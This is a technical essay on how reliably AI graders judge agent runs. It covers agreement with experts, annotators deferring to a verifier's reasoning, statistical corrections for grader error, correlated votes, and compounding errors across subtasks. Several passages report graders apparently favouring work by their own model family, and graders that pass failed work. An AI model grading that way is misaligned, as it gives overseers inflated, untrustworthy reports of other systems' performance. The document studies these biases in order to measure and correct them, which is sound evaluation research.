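By this measure, the grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. These figures leave out 12 tasks that the grader could not handle reliably, such as those that needed internet access.

The five-point gap is more significant than it sounds, because a grader that declared every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, a tie being only half a point from either preference. Measured from 50%, the GPT-5 grader is about three quarters of the way to the experts' level. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert comparison and don't consider the grader a full substitute for it.

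A grader can also agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still be lenient. Suppose that half of 100 items are good and that each expert mislabels 10% of the good items and 10% of the bad ones, independently of the other experts. Two experts then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items. A grader that passes all 50 good items and 10 of the 50 bad ones agrees with an expert, on average, on 45 of the good items and 37 of the bad ones, which is also 82%. But it passes a fifth of the bad work, so its labels give a success rate of 60%. The experts' labels give the correct rate of 50% on average, because they wrongly fail as many items as they wrongly pass.

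A grader can also exceed the ceiling. In this example, a perfect grader would agree with each expert 90% of the time. A grader that only matches the experts' 82% agreement can still make many errors, and they may all favour the agent.

Agreement also can't reveal mistakes that the experts and the grader share. If both overlook the same flaw in a convincing piece of work, the study counts the grader's pass as correct.

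Average agreement can also hide a bias towards particular models. OpenAI's grader agreed less with experts when judging work by capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to self-preference. Self-preference is plausible, but lower agreement doesn't show whether the grader scored that work too high or too low. The mean signed error for each model would show which.

### What happened when annotators saw the grader's reasoning

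The outside annotators in CUAVerifierBench labelled web runs in two stages. In the first, blind stage, they saw the task, the run and the Universal Verifier's rubric, but not its scores. In the second, they saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning, and could change their own verdicts. The table shows how the outcome labels changed.

| | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's agreement with annotators | 79% | 91% |
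| Verifier's kappa with annotators | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Verifier's false-fail rate | 62% | 35% |
| Verifier's false-pass rate | 5% | 4% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| Kappa between two annotators | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The annotators changed 34 verdicts, about one in six, and 31 of these went from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues take this as evidence that the verifier found faults the annotators had missed. The annotators may instead have deferred to the verifier.

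One annotator's comments support the first reading. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters but chose the wrong car, although a cheaper one was visible in the results. In another, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. Anyone can check these faults against the record. The annotator admitted giving too much credit to runs that looked mostly correct, so people can be lenient in much the same way as AI graders.

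The direction of the changes does little to show whether evidence or deference changed the annotators' minds. The published rates imply that in about four in five of the blind-stage disagreements, the annotators had passed the run and the strict verifier had failed it, so most changes would go from success to failure in either case. Only one of the 34 changes moved away from the verifier's verdict, which fits deference, but annotators who already agreed with the verifier had little reason to reconsider.

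The labels show that the annotators did not all defer completely to the verifier. If they had, any two of them would have agreed on every run, but their agreement rose by only about three points after they saw its reasoning. Their kappa fell because passes became rarer, which raised chance agreement. The figures imply that the annotators passed about 39% of runs before seeing the reasoning and about 25% afterwards.

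The annotators probably corrected some real oversights and deferred to the verifier in other cases, but the study can't show how many of each. A better test would have some annotators review their labels again without the verifier's reasoning, to see whether a second look is enough to find the same faults. Others would see persuasive reasoning for a wrong verdict, and deference would be a serious problem if they changed correct labels to wrong ones.

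This uncertainty affects the published comparison of graders on these runs, which uses the informed labels. The annotators had seen the Universal Verifier's arguments but not those of WebJudge or WebVoyager's grader, which gives the Universal Verifier an advantage. Rosset and colleagues also claim that the Universal Verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. That holds for the informed labels, but on the blind labels its kappa was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators. Even the blind labels weren't fully independent, because the annotators worked from the verifier's rubric and could have missed whatever the rubric left out.

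A fairer procedure would keep the blind labels as the main reference and treat the grader's objections as leads. A third expert could then check each alleged fault without knowing whether it came from a person or a model.

### When the reference labels are wrong

Expert labels can be too generous even when no grader has influenced them. Rosset and colleagues later judged 8 of 30 AgentRewardBench successes to be failures. In one of the 8, the agent had to open the item whose picture showed a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a mobile screenshot. A flawless grader would fail all 8 runs, so its false-fail rate on this sample, measured against the original labels, would be 27%.

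With only 30 runs, the true share of wrong passes among similar runs could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%. The recheck also covered only successes, so it could not reveal good runs that the original experts had wrongly failed.

Scripts can also make the opposite mistake and reject successful runs. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the OSWorld desktop benchmark. None of the runs the scripts accepted turned out to be failures. But two annotators reviewed the rejected runs and found 37 and 35 successes respectively, with 34 in common.

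In one task, the agent had to change Chrome's language to Korean. It did so through a shell command, but the script accepted only one method. In another, the agent had to name a photo after the mountain in it, and chose "Mount Huashan.jpg". The script accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg" but not that combination. In a third, more debatable case, the agent had to add a column to a table with columns A and B, and it used column D. The task didn't specify a position, but the script checked only column C.

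These faulty labels greatly changed the apparent leniency of VAGEN, the AI grader Cui and colleagues were testing. The table gives its precision in per cent for two agents, along with false-pass rates calculated from the published figures.

| Agent | Reference labels | Precision | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Scripts | 79.2 | about 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Corrected by people | 94.0 | about 11 |
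| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Scripts | 61.9 | about 15 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Corrected by people | 88.5 | about 5 |

If a share u of the runs labelled as failures are really successes, and the grader passes a share v of those runs, its measured false-pass rate is

$$f_{\text{measured}} = (1-u)f + u\,v$$

where f is its true false-pass rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs, u was about 21%. Even a perfect grader, with f at 0 and v at 1, would therefore appear to pass 21% of failures.

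Wrong labels from OSWorld's scripts affect some of the evidence that AI graders are lenient. Andrade and colleagues also used these scripts as reference labels, for an agent from the same UI-TARS-1.5 family. In the corrected data for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, about 11% of the runs the scripts had rejected were successes. A similar share of wrong labels in the Georgia Tech data could account for most of GPT-5's 14% false-pass rate on desktop tasks, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 58% rate.

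Rechecking only the items on which the grader and the labels disagree saves time, but every correction then favours the grader, and failures that both passed remain in the data as successes. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well would give an estimate of how many such failures remain.

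## Correcting scores for a grader's known errors

Researchers can still use a lenient grader to estimate an agent's success rate if they know how often the grader passes failed runs and fails successful ones. Correcting the overall score for these errors can show that the true success rate is far below a reported 83%, but not which of the passed runs were failures.

### From the reported rate back to the true rate

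As before, s is the true success rate, t the share of successful runs that the grader passes, and f its false-pass rate. Successful runs that pass make up a share st of all runs, and failed runs that pass make up a share (1 − s)f. The reported success rate q is the sum of the two:

$$q = s\,t + (1-s)\,f$$

Solving for s gives

$$s = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

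The lenient grader from the earlier worked example has a t of 0.96 and an f of 0.75. If an agent succeeds on 40% of its runs, the grader passes 0.4 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.834, or about 83%, of them. The correction gives (0.834 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) = 0.084 / 0.21 = 0.4, which is the agent's true success rate.

This grader would report a success rate of 75% for an agent that always failed and 96% for one that always succeeded. The reported rates span only 21 points, so a one-point difference between them corresponds to a real difference of nearly five points. If the grader reports less than 75%, the formula gives a negative success rate. That can happen by chance in a small sample, or because the error rates no longer apply.

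### How wide the interval becomes

Dividing by 0.21 also increases the sampling error. If the grader judges 1,000 runs and passes 83.4% of them, the 95% confidence interval for the reported rate is about ±2.3 points. After the correction, the interval is ±11 points, even if t and f are known exactly.

In practice, researchers estimate t and f from a calibration set, which consists of runs that both the experts and the grader have judged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this extra uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

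$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{s}) \approx \frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{(1-s)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{s^2\, t(1-t)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here n is the number of runs the grader judges without expert labels, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of failures and successes in the calibration set. The three terms in the brackets come from the uncertainty in q, f and t.

Suppose the calibration set has 100 successes, of which the grader passes 96, and 100 failures, of which it passes 75. It then passes 834 of 1,000 new runs. Lee and colleagues' procedure, which adapts a method from epidemiology, goes as follows:

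1. Add one pass and one fail to the counts for each half of the calibration set, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. This changes t to 97/102, or 95.1%, and f to 76/102, or 74.5%.
2. Add about 1.92 passes and 1.92 fails to the new runs, which changes q to 83.3%.
3. Put these adjusted values into the correction formula, which gives 42.6%.
4. Shift the result slightly to allow for the uncertainty in t and f. Here the shift is −0.7 points, so the centre of the interval is 41.9%.
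5. Calculate the variance from the adjusted values and multiply its square root by 1.96. This gives ±27.5 points, and any part of the interval below 0% or above 100% is cut off.

The best single estimate is still 40%, but the interval runs from 14% to 69%. Grading more runs would hardly narrow it, because about three quarters of the variance comes from the uncertainty in f. Labelling more failures would narrow it more. Lee and colleagues give a shortcut for dividing the labels between failures and successes, but it assumes an accurate grader. For this grader, the shortcut would give slightly fewer failures than successes, whereas the full variance formula gives about 3.3 failures for every success.

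The experts could instead label 200 randomly chosen runs by this agent and ignore the grader. That would give an interval of about ±7 points, much narrower than the corrected score's. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a grader that is equally accurate on good and bad work must be right more than 85% of the time before correcting its scores can give a more precise estimate than using the same number of labels to measure the agent directly. At 90% accuracy, the corrected score is more precise if the agent's true success rate is between 17% and 83%.

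None of the seven graders tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, met this condition. GPT-4.1 Mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

The corrected intervals are reliable when the assumptions hold. In simulations with 200 labels, a t of 90% and an f of 30%, they contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few true rates. On Chatbot Arena votes, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

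### Using labels from the same agent

Prediction-powered inference corrects the score without dividing by t − f, using expert labels for a random sample of the runs by the agent being scored. In the simplest version, researchers measure how much the grader overstates the success rate on the labelled runs and subtract that amount from the rate it reports on the rest.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the grader counts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula that can be written as

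$$\hat{s} = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{lab}})$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the success rate in the expert labels, $q_{\text{lab}}$ is the grader's pass rate on those same runs, and $q_{\text{new}}$ is its pass rate on the unlabelled ones. If the grader passes more of the unlabelled runs, the labelled sample was probably a little worse than average, so the estimate moves up. The weight λ is chosen to minimise the variance. For a grader that can't tell good work from bad, λ is close to zero and the estimate is simply the experts' success rate.

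With 200 labels and 1,000 further runs, the lenient grader in the example narrows the experts' interval only from about ±6.8 to ±6.6 points. A grader that passes 95% of successes and 5% of failures would narrow it to about ±3.9. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can more than halve the number of labels needed if the grader is no more capable than the model it grades.

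Labels from one agent can't simply be reused to correct another agent's score. In the example, the grader overstates the success rate by 43 points for an agent that succeeds 40% of the time. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, it reports 92%, an overstatement of 12 points. Subtracting 43 points from the reported 92% would give 49%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the right answer, 80%, as long as t and f are the same for both agents.

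### A veto and a regression across 14 graders

In Jain and colleagues' study of feedback on student programs, a majority vote of the 14 graders reduced the largest error from 17.6 points to 14.8. After the researchers recovered most of the missing verdicts, the majority vote reduced it to 4.8.

Jain and colleagues' first remedy was a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least 4 of the 14 graders reject it. This cut the largest error to 2.8 points. They used the expert labels to choose the threshold of four, so the veto still requires some labelling, and its error on a new model could be larger.

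The veto still caught only 31% of invalid items, compared with 19% for the majority vote, while passing 95.5% of valid ones. Its estimates were accurate largely because about 92% of the feedback was valid. At that rate, the formula implies that false passes add about 5 points to the estimated share of valid feedback and false fails remove about 4, so the errors nearly cancel. If only half the feedback were valid, the same veto would overstate that share by about 32 points.

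The second remedy applies the misclassification formula to every pair of writer and grader at once. If $s_i$ is the true share of valid feedback from writer i, the predicted pass rate from grader j is

$$\hat{P}_{ij} = s_i\,t_j + (1-s_i)\,f_j$$

Fourteen models wrote feedback and the same 14 graded it, which gives 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknowns. The pass rates alone can't determine the unknowns, because if all the feedback were slightly better and all the graders slightly stricter, the pass rates could be exactly the same. Jain and colleagues therefore added a penalty for departing from the values in the expert-labelled sets. In that penalty, they gave the graders' failure-detection rates ten times the weight of their acceptance rates.

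Without any labelled sets, this regression was off by as much as 15.8 points. With one, it did about as well as the best vote, and with five, the error fell to 1.2 points. There were only six labelled sets, so calibrating on five left one for testing. The 1.2 is the average error over the six possible test sets, while the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six errors. Still, with four or more labelled sets, even the regression's worst result beat the best vote.

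The test was also fairly easy, because the true shares of valid feedback ranged only from 86.5% to 95.4%. Predicting each share as the average of the other five, without using a grader, would be off by 2.3 points on average. The regression roughly halves that error, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would work for a model much better or worse than those in the calibration set.

### When a stronger agent makes subtler mistakes

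The regression assumes that each grader's error rates are the same for every model it grades. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and the Rogan-Gladen correction needs it too if the labels come from a different agent. Following Fiedler, the resulting error in the corrected score can be written as

$$\frac{s\,\Delta t + (1-s)\,\Delta f}{t - f}$$

Here s is the new agent's true success rate, t and f are the old error rates, and Δt and Δf are the changes in those rates for the new agent.

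The Georgia Tech web tasks show how large this error can be. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 63% of the weaker agents' failures but 47% of the stronger agent's. For the stronger agent, the grader would report a success rate of 70% instead of the true 47%. If researchers corrected that score with the failure-detection rate from the weaker agents, they would get 63%, assuming the grader passed the same share of successes for all three agents. That is still 16 points too high, so the correction would remove only about a third of the error.

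The same pattern appears outside agent work. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model grade all the solutions without seeing the correct answers. As the solvers became stronger, the graders caught substantially fewer wrong solutions and accepted slightly more correct ones. Both changes raise the corrected score, so a correction calibrated on weak models overstates the scores of strong ones.

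*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on graders used in training, reports that one grader's failure-detection rate fell from 68% to 17% as the model it graded became stronger. The grader's false-fail rate also varied with task difficulty, from 49% on the hardest quarter of problems to 0.6% on the easiest. A new mix of tasks can therefore invalidate a calibration even if the agent stays the same.

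A shared calibration can even reverse the ranking of two models. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice biology questions. The grader, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning but not its final answer. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows the estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
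|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, with labels from each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the comparison worse than no correction, mainly because of false fails. The grader accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and the correction wrongly counted Gemma's lower pass rate as more wrong answers. PPI++ put the right model ahead, but its interval still did not contain the true difference.

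Fiedler recommends publishing t − f for each model, along with the difference between the models and its confidence interval. A large difference is a clear warning against using a shared correction, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically tied.

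Small calibration sets can easily miss a change that matters. With 100 labelled failures from each of two agents and a false-pass rate near 75%, the difference between their false-pass rates has a margin of error of about ±12 points, so a real rise of 10 points could go unnoticed. For an agent with a true success rate of 60%, that rise would add 19 points to the corrected score of the very lenient grader in the earlier example. Checking the assumption properly takes many labels from the new agent, so sharing a calibration then saves much less labelling.

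### Why more votes don't remove a shared bias

Majority voting needs no labels, but it strengthens whichever verdict the graders already give more often. If a grader has a 75% chance of passing each failed run, and its votes are independent, a majority of five votes passes about 90% of failed runs. Independent votes reduce false passes only if the graders catch each failure more often than not.

Repeated votes by the same model aren't independent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked graders to choose the better of two answers in an adversarial test, then measured how strongly each model's errors correlated across repeated votes. The correlation, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means the same mistakes every time, was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest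 Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Such repeated mistakes are also why the gains from voting in RuVerBench stopped after three to five votes, although Peng and colleagues found that voting helped more on coding runs than on research reports.

Using different models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that k graders are worth is

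$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho}$$

where ρ is the average correlation. Nine graders with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. Independent graders with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two related datasets, the panel did worse than its best member. Weighting the votes more cleverly closed at most 11% of the gap, even when the method had access to the correct answers.

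Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and used the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Graders may also share fewer errors on agent work, since the three leading graders in RuVerBench made mostly different mistakes.

That doesn't mean their errors are independent. Suppose two graders are each wrong on 10% of criteria, and define their overlap as the share of criteria both get wrong, out of those at least one gets wrong. If their errors were independent, the overlap would be about 5%. The 21% overlap on coding would correspond to a correlation of about 0.27, which would make three graders worth roughly two independent ones. A small panel of different models might therefore help with this kind of grading, but Peng and colleagues tested only repeated votes by the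 same model.

A stricter rule is to pass work only if every grader accepts it. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes this rule for graders that share blind spots. The only bad work that reaches each new grader is work that all the earlier ones accepted, so the new grader catches less of it than its average detection rate suggests. In one example, half of the answers are correct, and each grader accepts every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones. After five graders, 99.8% of the accepted answers would be correct if the graders' errors were independent, but only 95.3% if the errors had a correlation of 0.3. If the graders also reject good work, adding more of them can eventually make the accepted answers worse, because each new grader rejects a larger share of the remaining good answers than of the remaining bad ones.

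Further checks can't catch bad work that every grader misses, like the quarter of invalid feedback that all 14 graders missed in Jain and colleagues' study. If half of the feedback in the study had been valid, requiring all 14 graders to accept an item would have let through about one invalid item for every two valid ones, because the graders unanimously accepted only 58% of the valid items. Han recommends using graders that differ in model family, type of input or source of evidence, instead of adding more of the same kind. The graders on Kohli's panel came from seven model families and still made many of the same mistakes, so using different evidence may matter more than using a different model.

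## Why validation gets harder as subtasks multiply

Splitting a task into subtasks makes the grader harder to validate, even though it should make grading easier by narrowing each question. If a run passes only when every subtask passes, small grading errors on the subtasks compound in the verdict on the whole run. Failures of any one subtask also become rare, so experts have to label a lot of good work to find them. The grader has to search a long record for each answer, and one early failure can change the correct verdict on every later subtask.

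### When every subtask must succeed

Suppose a task has 20 required subtasks and an agent does each one correctly 95% of the time. If failures are independent, the agent completes all 20 in about 36% of runs (0.95²⁰).

As before, t and f are the shares of good and failed work that a grader passes, here counted by subtask. With k subtasks, each done correctly with probability p, the two success rates are

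$$\text{true} = p^k, \qquad \text{reported} = \big(p\,t + (1-p)\,f\big)^k$$

If an agent has an independent 95% chance of completing each of 20 subtasks, and a run passes only when every subtask passes, small grading errors can greatly change the share of runs that pass. A grader that accepts all good subtasks but misses half of the failures passes 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 97.5% of subtasks and 0.975²⁰, or 60%, of runs. A strict grader that catches every failure but rejects 2% of good subtasks passes 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1% of subtasks and only 24% of runs.

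Both graders look excellent on single subtasks, where the lenient one is right 97.5% of the time and the strict one 98.1%. The gap between their reported scores comes almost entirely from the number of subtasks:

| Required subtasks | True success | Lenient grader reports | Strict grader reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| 5 | 77% | 88% | 70% |
| 10 | 60% | 78% | 49% |
| 20 | 36% | 60% | 24% |
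| 50 | 8% | 28% | 3% |

The lenient grader passes half of failed subtasks. When runs have 20 subtasks, it passes a smaller share of failed runs, 38%, because a run with several failed subtasks gives it several chances to detect one. Even so, two in five of the runs it passes are failures.

This arithmetic assumes that the agent's failures are independent and that the grader's errors are too. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) provides some support for the first assumption. It found that agents' success falls geometrically with the number of dependent steps, as p^k does, and projected a 24% success rate for production tasks of a hundred steps.

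Other data fit the independence assumption badly. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 305 desktop tasks with an average of 9.2 subgoals, each of which the agent had to finish before starting the next. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 86.7% of the feasible subgoals. If failures were independent, it would have completed all of them in roughly 27% of tasks, but it did so in 77.7%. Failures cluster because an agent that gets stuck early also fails the later subgoals. The formula can therefore greatly underestimate the share of successful runs.

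Grading errors can cluster too. If the lenient grader either missed every failure in a run or caught them all, it would report 68% instead of 60%. If the strict grader's mistaken rejections all fell in the same 2% of runs, it would report 35% instead of 24%, almost the true figure. Subtask error rates alone therefore don't determine the error in the final score, so researchers also have to check some whole runs.

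Wang and colleagues validated their grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly on steps and subgoals. It judged correctly whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, nearly as often as independent human reviewers (95.6%). But their headline score counts only tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal, and the 94.1% doesn't measure how often the grader is right about a whole task. If errors were independent, the grader would judge every subgoal correctly in about 57% of tasks, and the reviewers in about 66%. Some of those errors wouldn't change the task's result, since a run with three failed subgoals still fails if the grader misses one of them.

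### What averaging hides

Averaging the subtask scores avoids the compounding. In the example, the true average is 95%, the lenient grader gives 97.5% and the strict one gives 93.1%. The errors are 2.5 and 1.9 points, instead of 24 and 12.

But the lenient grader has still halved the reported number of failures, which is easy to overlook when the score changes so little. The average is also a poor measure of how often the agent completes the whole task. An agent that fails one of 20 subtasks in every run averages 95% but never completes the task. An agent that fails every subtask in one run out of 20 and passes everything in the rest has the same average, but it completes the task in 95% of runs.

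The choice between the two scoring rules can change which model ranks higher. In the OSWorld-Pro results, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a larger share of the feasible subgoals than Claude Opus 4.8 (93.1% against 86.7%) but finished every subgoal in a smaller share of tasks (74.8% against 77.7%).

GPT-5.6 Sol was also the grader here. Wang and colleagues were less worried about self-preference because it scored itself below four other agents on the all-or-nothing score. By the share of subgoals completed, however, the three GPT-5.6 agents took the top three places. They may simply get further before failing, but slight leniency towards the grader's own model family would also be harder to detect in an average.

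### Finding enough failures to measure

In the worst case, where a grader's true failure-detection rate is 50%, the number of failures needed to measure it with a 95% margin of ±5 points is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 384$$

If 5% of subtasks fail, finding 384 failures requires labeling about 7,700 randomly chosen subtasks. Peng and colleagues needed about 500 person-hours for 2,458 labels, or 12 minutes each, including the second opinion. At that pace, 7,700 labels would take about 1,600 hours. Peng and colleagues put skilled technical annotation in the United States at $49 an hour, so measuring one error rate of one grader would cost about $77,000.

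Validating verdicts on whole runs would take less annotator time. In the 20-subtask example, 64% of runs fail, so 600 runs would contain 384 failures. Sun and colleagues' annotators needed 47 minutes per run, so labelling 600 runs would take about 470 hours. The comparison is rough because the two teams labelled different material. Whole-run labels also don't show which subtasks the grader misjudges.

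Sampling by the grader's verdict reduces the labelling work. Researchers run the grader first, label a larger share of the subtasks it rejected than of those it passed, and weight the labels to correct for the uneven sampling. For example, if a grader misses half of the failures and rejects 2% of good subtasks, it rejects only 4.4% of all subtasks, but more than half of those are real failures, compared with 2.6% of the subtasks it passes. Labelling about 580 rejections and 4,100 passes gives the same ±5 points with 40% fewer labels, and takes about 950 hours in total.

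Sampling by verdict saves a limited amount because the failures that the grader missed are still scattered among thousands of good subtasks. The saving shrinks as the grader improves, and is only about 8% for a grader that catches 90% of failures.

Graders can be more accurate on some kinds of subtask than on others. In Peng and colleagues' coding data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a balanced accuracy of 87.8% on criteria about planning but 72.1% on those about tool use. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 80.1% and 59.2%. A pooled error rate would therefore be wrong for an agent whose tasks involve more tool use than the validation sample did. Estimating the error rate separately for each kind of subtask raises the labeling time again. With four kinds of subtask, each failing 5% of the time, this would take about 30,700 random labels and over 6,000 hours, or about 3,800 hours with sampling by verdict.

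Existing test sets are much smaller than this. The coding part of that benchmark has 843 criteria, and agents failed 145 of them. Those failures are enough to measure a detection rate near 50% to within about 8 points. For a type of criterion that accounts for a quarter of those failures, the margin doubles to about 16 points.

Knowing the lenient grader's detection rate to within 5 points still leaves some doubt about the final score. If the grader passes 97.5% of subtasks, applying the correction formula to each subtask and compounding the result gives a true success rate between 32% and 39%.

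The false-fail rate needs to be measured even more precisely. If the strict grader rejected 1% of good subtasks instead of 2%, the corrected success rate would be 29%, and if it rejected 3%, the corrected rate would be 44%. Finding failures takes more effort than finding good subtasks, which are plentiful. About 750 good subtasks are enough to measure a 2% false-fail rate to within one percentage point.

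### More to read for each verdict

Tasks with more subtasks also tend to leave longer records. The coding trajectories that Peng and colleagues used average 49,400 tokens, compared with 7,100 for research reports, and some run to 180 turns. Evidence for one criterion can be spread across the whole record. To decide whether an agent always used a tool correctly, the grader has to find and check every relevant call, including failed attempts that the agent later repaired.

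Grading 20 criteria takes the least compute when the grader receives the record once and returns all 20 verdicts. But graders in the study described earlier became less accurate on coding runs when they judged four or five criteria per call. Judging one criterion per call avoids that loss, but the grader must then process the same 49,400 tokens 20 times, or nearly a million tokens per run.

Batching criteria affects validation as well as cost. If researchers validate a grader one criterion at a time and later run it on batches, they are effectively using a different grader, and the published accuracy applies only to the arrangement they tested.

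Batched grading can still be accurate. Wang and colleagues sent each desktop run in a single request, with up to hundreds of screenshots, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged all the subgoals together. Its accuracy on subgoals rose from 83.8% without explicit reasoning to 94.1% at the highest reasoning setting, at a cost of about $250 for the whole set. More reasoning may compensate for making many decisions at once. But their main comparison has no version with one subgoal per request, so the accuracy lost to batching is unknown. Requests of this size also caused errors with models from other developers, which limited the choice of grader.

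### AgentJudgeBench and vaguer requests

A grader can struggle even when the workflow is short. For *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) built 3,808 workflows in which an agent must choose two to five tools from a list of 8 to 19 and call them in the right order, often using the result of one call in the next. They rewrote each request at three levels of difficulty. The harder versions are vaguer but require the same sequence of calls.

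Five models wrote plans for these requests without running them. A script compared each plan with the correct sequence and scored it from 0 to 1 on each of four aspects, which were tool choice, input structure, call order and coverage of the request. Six AI graders scored the same aspects as 0, 0.5 or 1. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between the two scores, as in GDPval.

Under this measure, a grader that gives everything full marks has an average agreement equal to the average quality of the plans. The table compares this baseline, calculated from the published quality scores, with the best grader at each level. All figures are percentages averaged over the five models that wrote the plans.

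| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best grader, shown the correct sequence | 94.0 | 90.0 | 83.4 |
| Best grader, not shown it | 92.1 | 87.7 | 79.7 |
| Full marks for everything | 88.9 | 84.6 | 75.5 |

Verma and colleagues emphasise that, without the correct sequence, all six graders, whatever their size, converged on 77% to 82% agreement on hard requests. They call this a structural ceiling that larger models can't overcome. The range describes averages better than individual cases, because agreement ran from 69% to 85% depending on which model had written the plans.

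The last row suggests that much of the decline occurred because vaguer requests led to worse plans while the graders kept giving high marks. On hard plans by Llama 3.3 70B, giving full marks to everything would have produced about 84.5% agreement, and the six graders reached 83.3% to 84.6%. Their prompt told them to start from full marks, which Verma and colleagues list as one of the causes. Starting from half marks instead raised agreement by at most a point on plans from three models, but by 4.1 points on plans from Llama 3.1 8B and 5.6 points on plans from SmolLM3 3B, the two small models.

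Graders' accuracy also depended on the shape of the workflow. They did best when one result fed several separate calls, and worst when several results fed into one call or when the calls formed a loop. This fits the idea that dependence makes grading harder. But the benchmark defines difficulty as vagueness and has no workflow that needs more than five calls, so it doesn't measure how accuracy changes as subtasks multiply.

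### When one failure leads to the next

Suppose an agent is booking a trip that involves ten subtasks, and it chooses the wrong flight in the third. It then completes the remaining seven subtasks correctly for that flight, including entering the passenger's details and picking a seat. Experts who label this run have to decide whether it contains one failure or eight.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs for *AgentProcessBench*. Once an agent made an error, they marked every later step that depended on it as wrong until the agent corrected the error or moved on to something unrelated. Rosset and colleagues instead write their web rubrics so that an agent loses points for each mistake only once.

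Both rules are reasonable, but they can give the same grader very different detection rates. A grader that rejects only the choice of flight catches one of eight failures under the first rule, a rate of 12.5%, and the only failure under the second, a rate of 100%. Readers therefore need to know how each team treated the steps after an error before comparing published detection rates.

Even with a clear rule, experts disagree about individual steps. Fan and colleagues' annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.77, when they could see labels suggested by three AI models. When a separate group relabelled 100 runs without the suggestions, its labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps. This modest drop suggests that the first figure slightly overstates how clear the labels are.

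Finding where a run first went wrong is harder than labelling its steps. The best of 20 graders, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of runs. The graders also leaned towards calling steps correct. Under a rule that carries errors forward, missing the first one can make every later verdict wrong.

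Fan and colleagues tested whether their rule was useful by having graders choose the best of eight runs on general-assistant tasks. Without the rule, the success rate of the chosen runs fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with one grader and from 58.5% to 52.8% with another, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% with a third. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 53 tasks, so the changes would amount to seven, three and two tasks, which is weak evidence either way.

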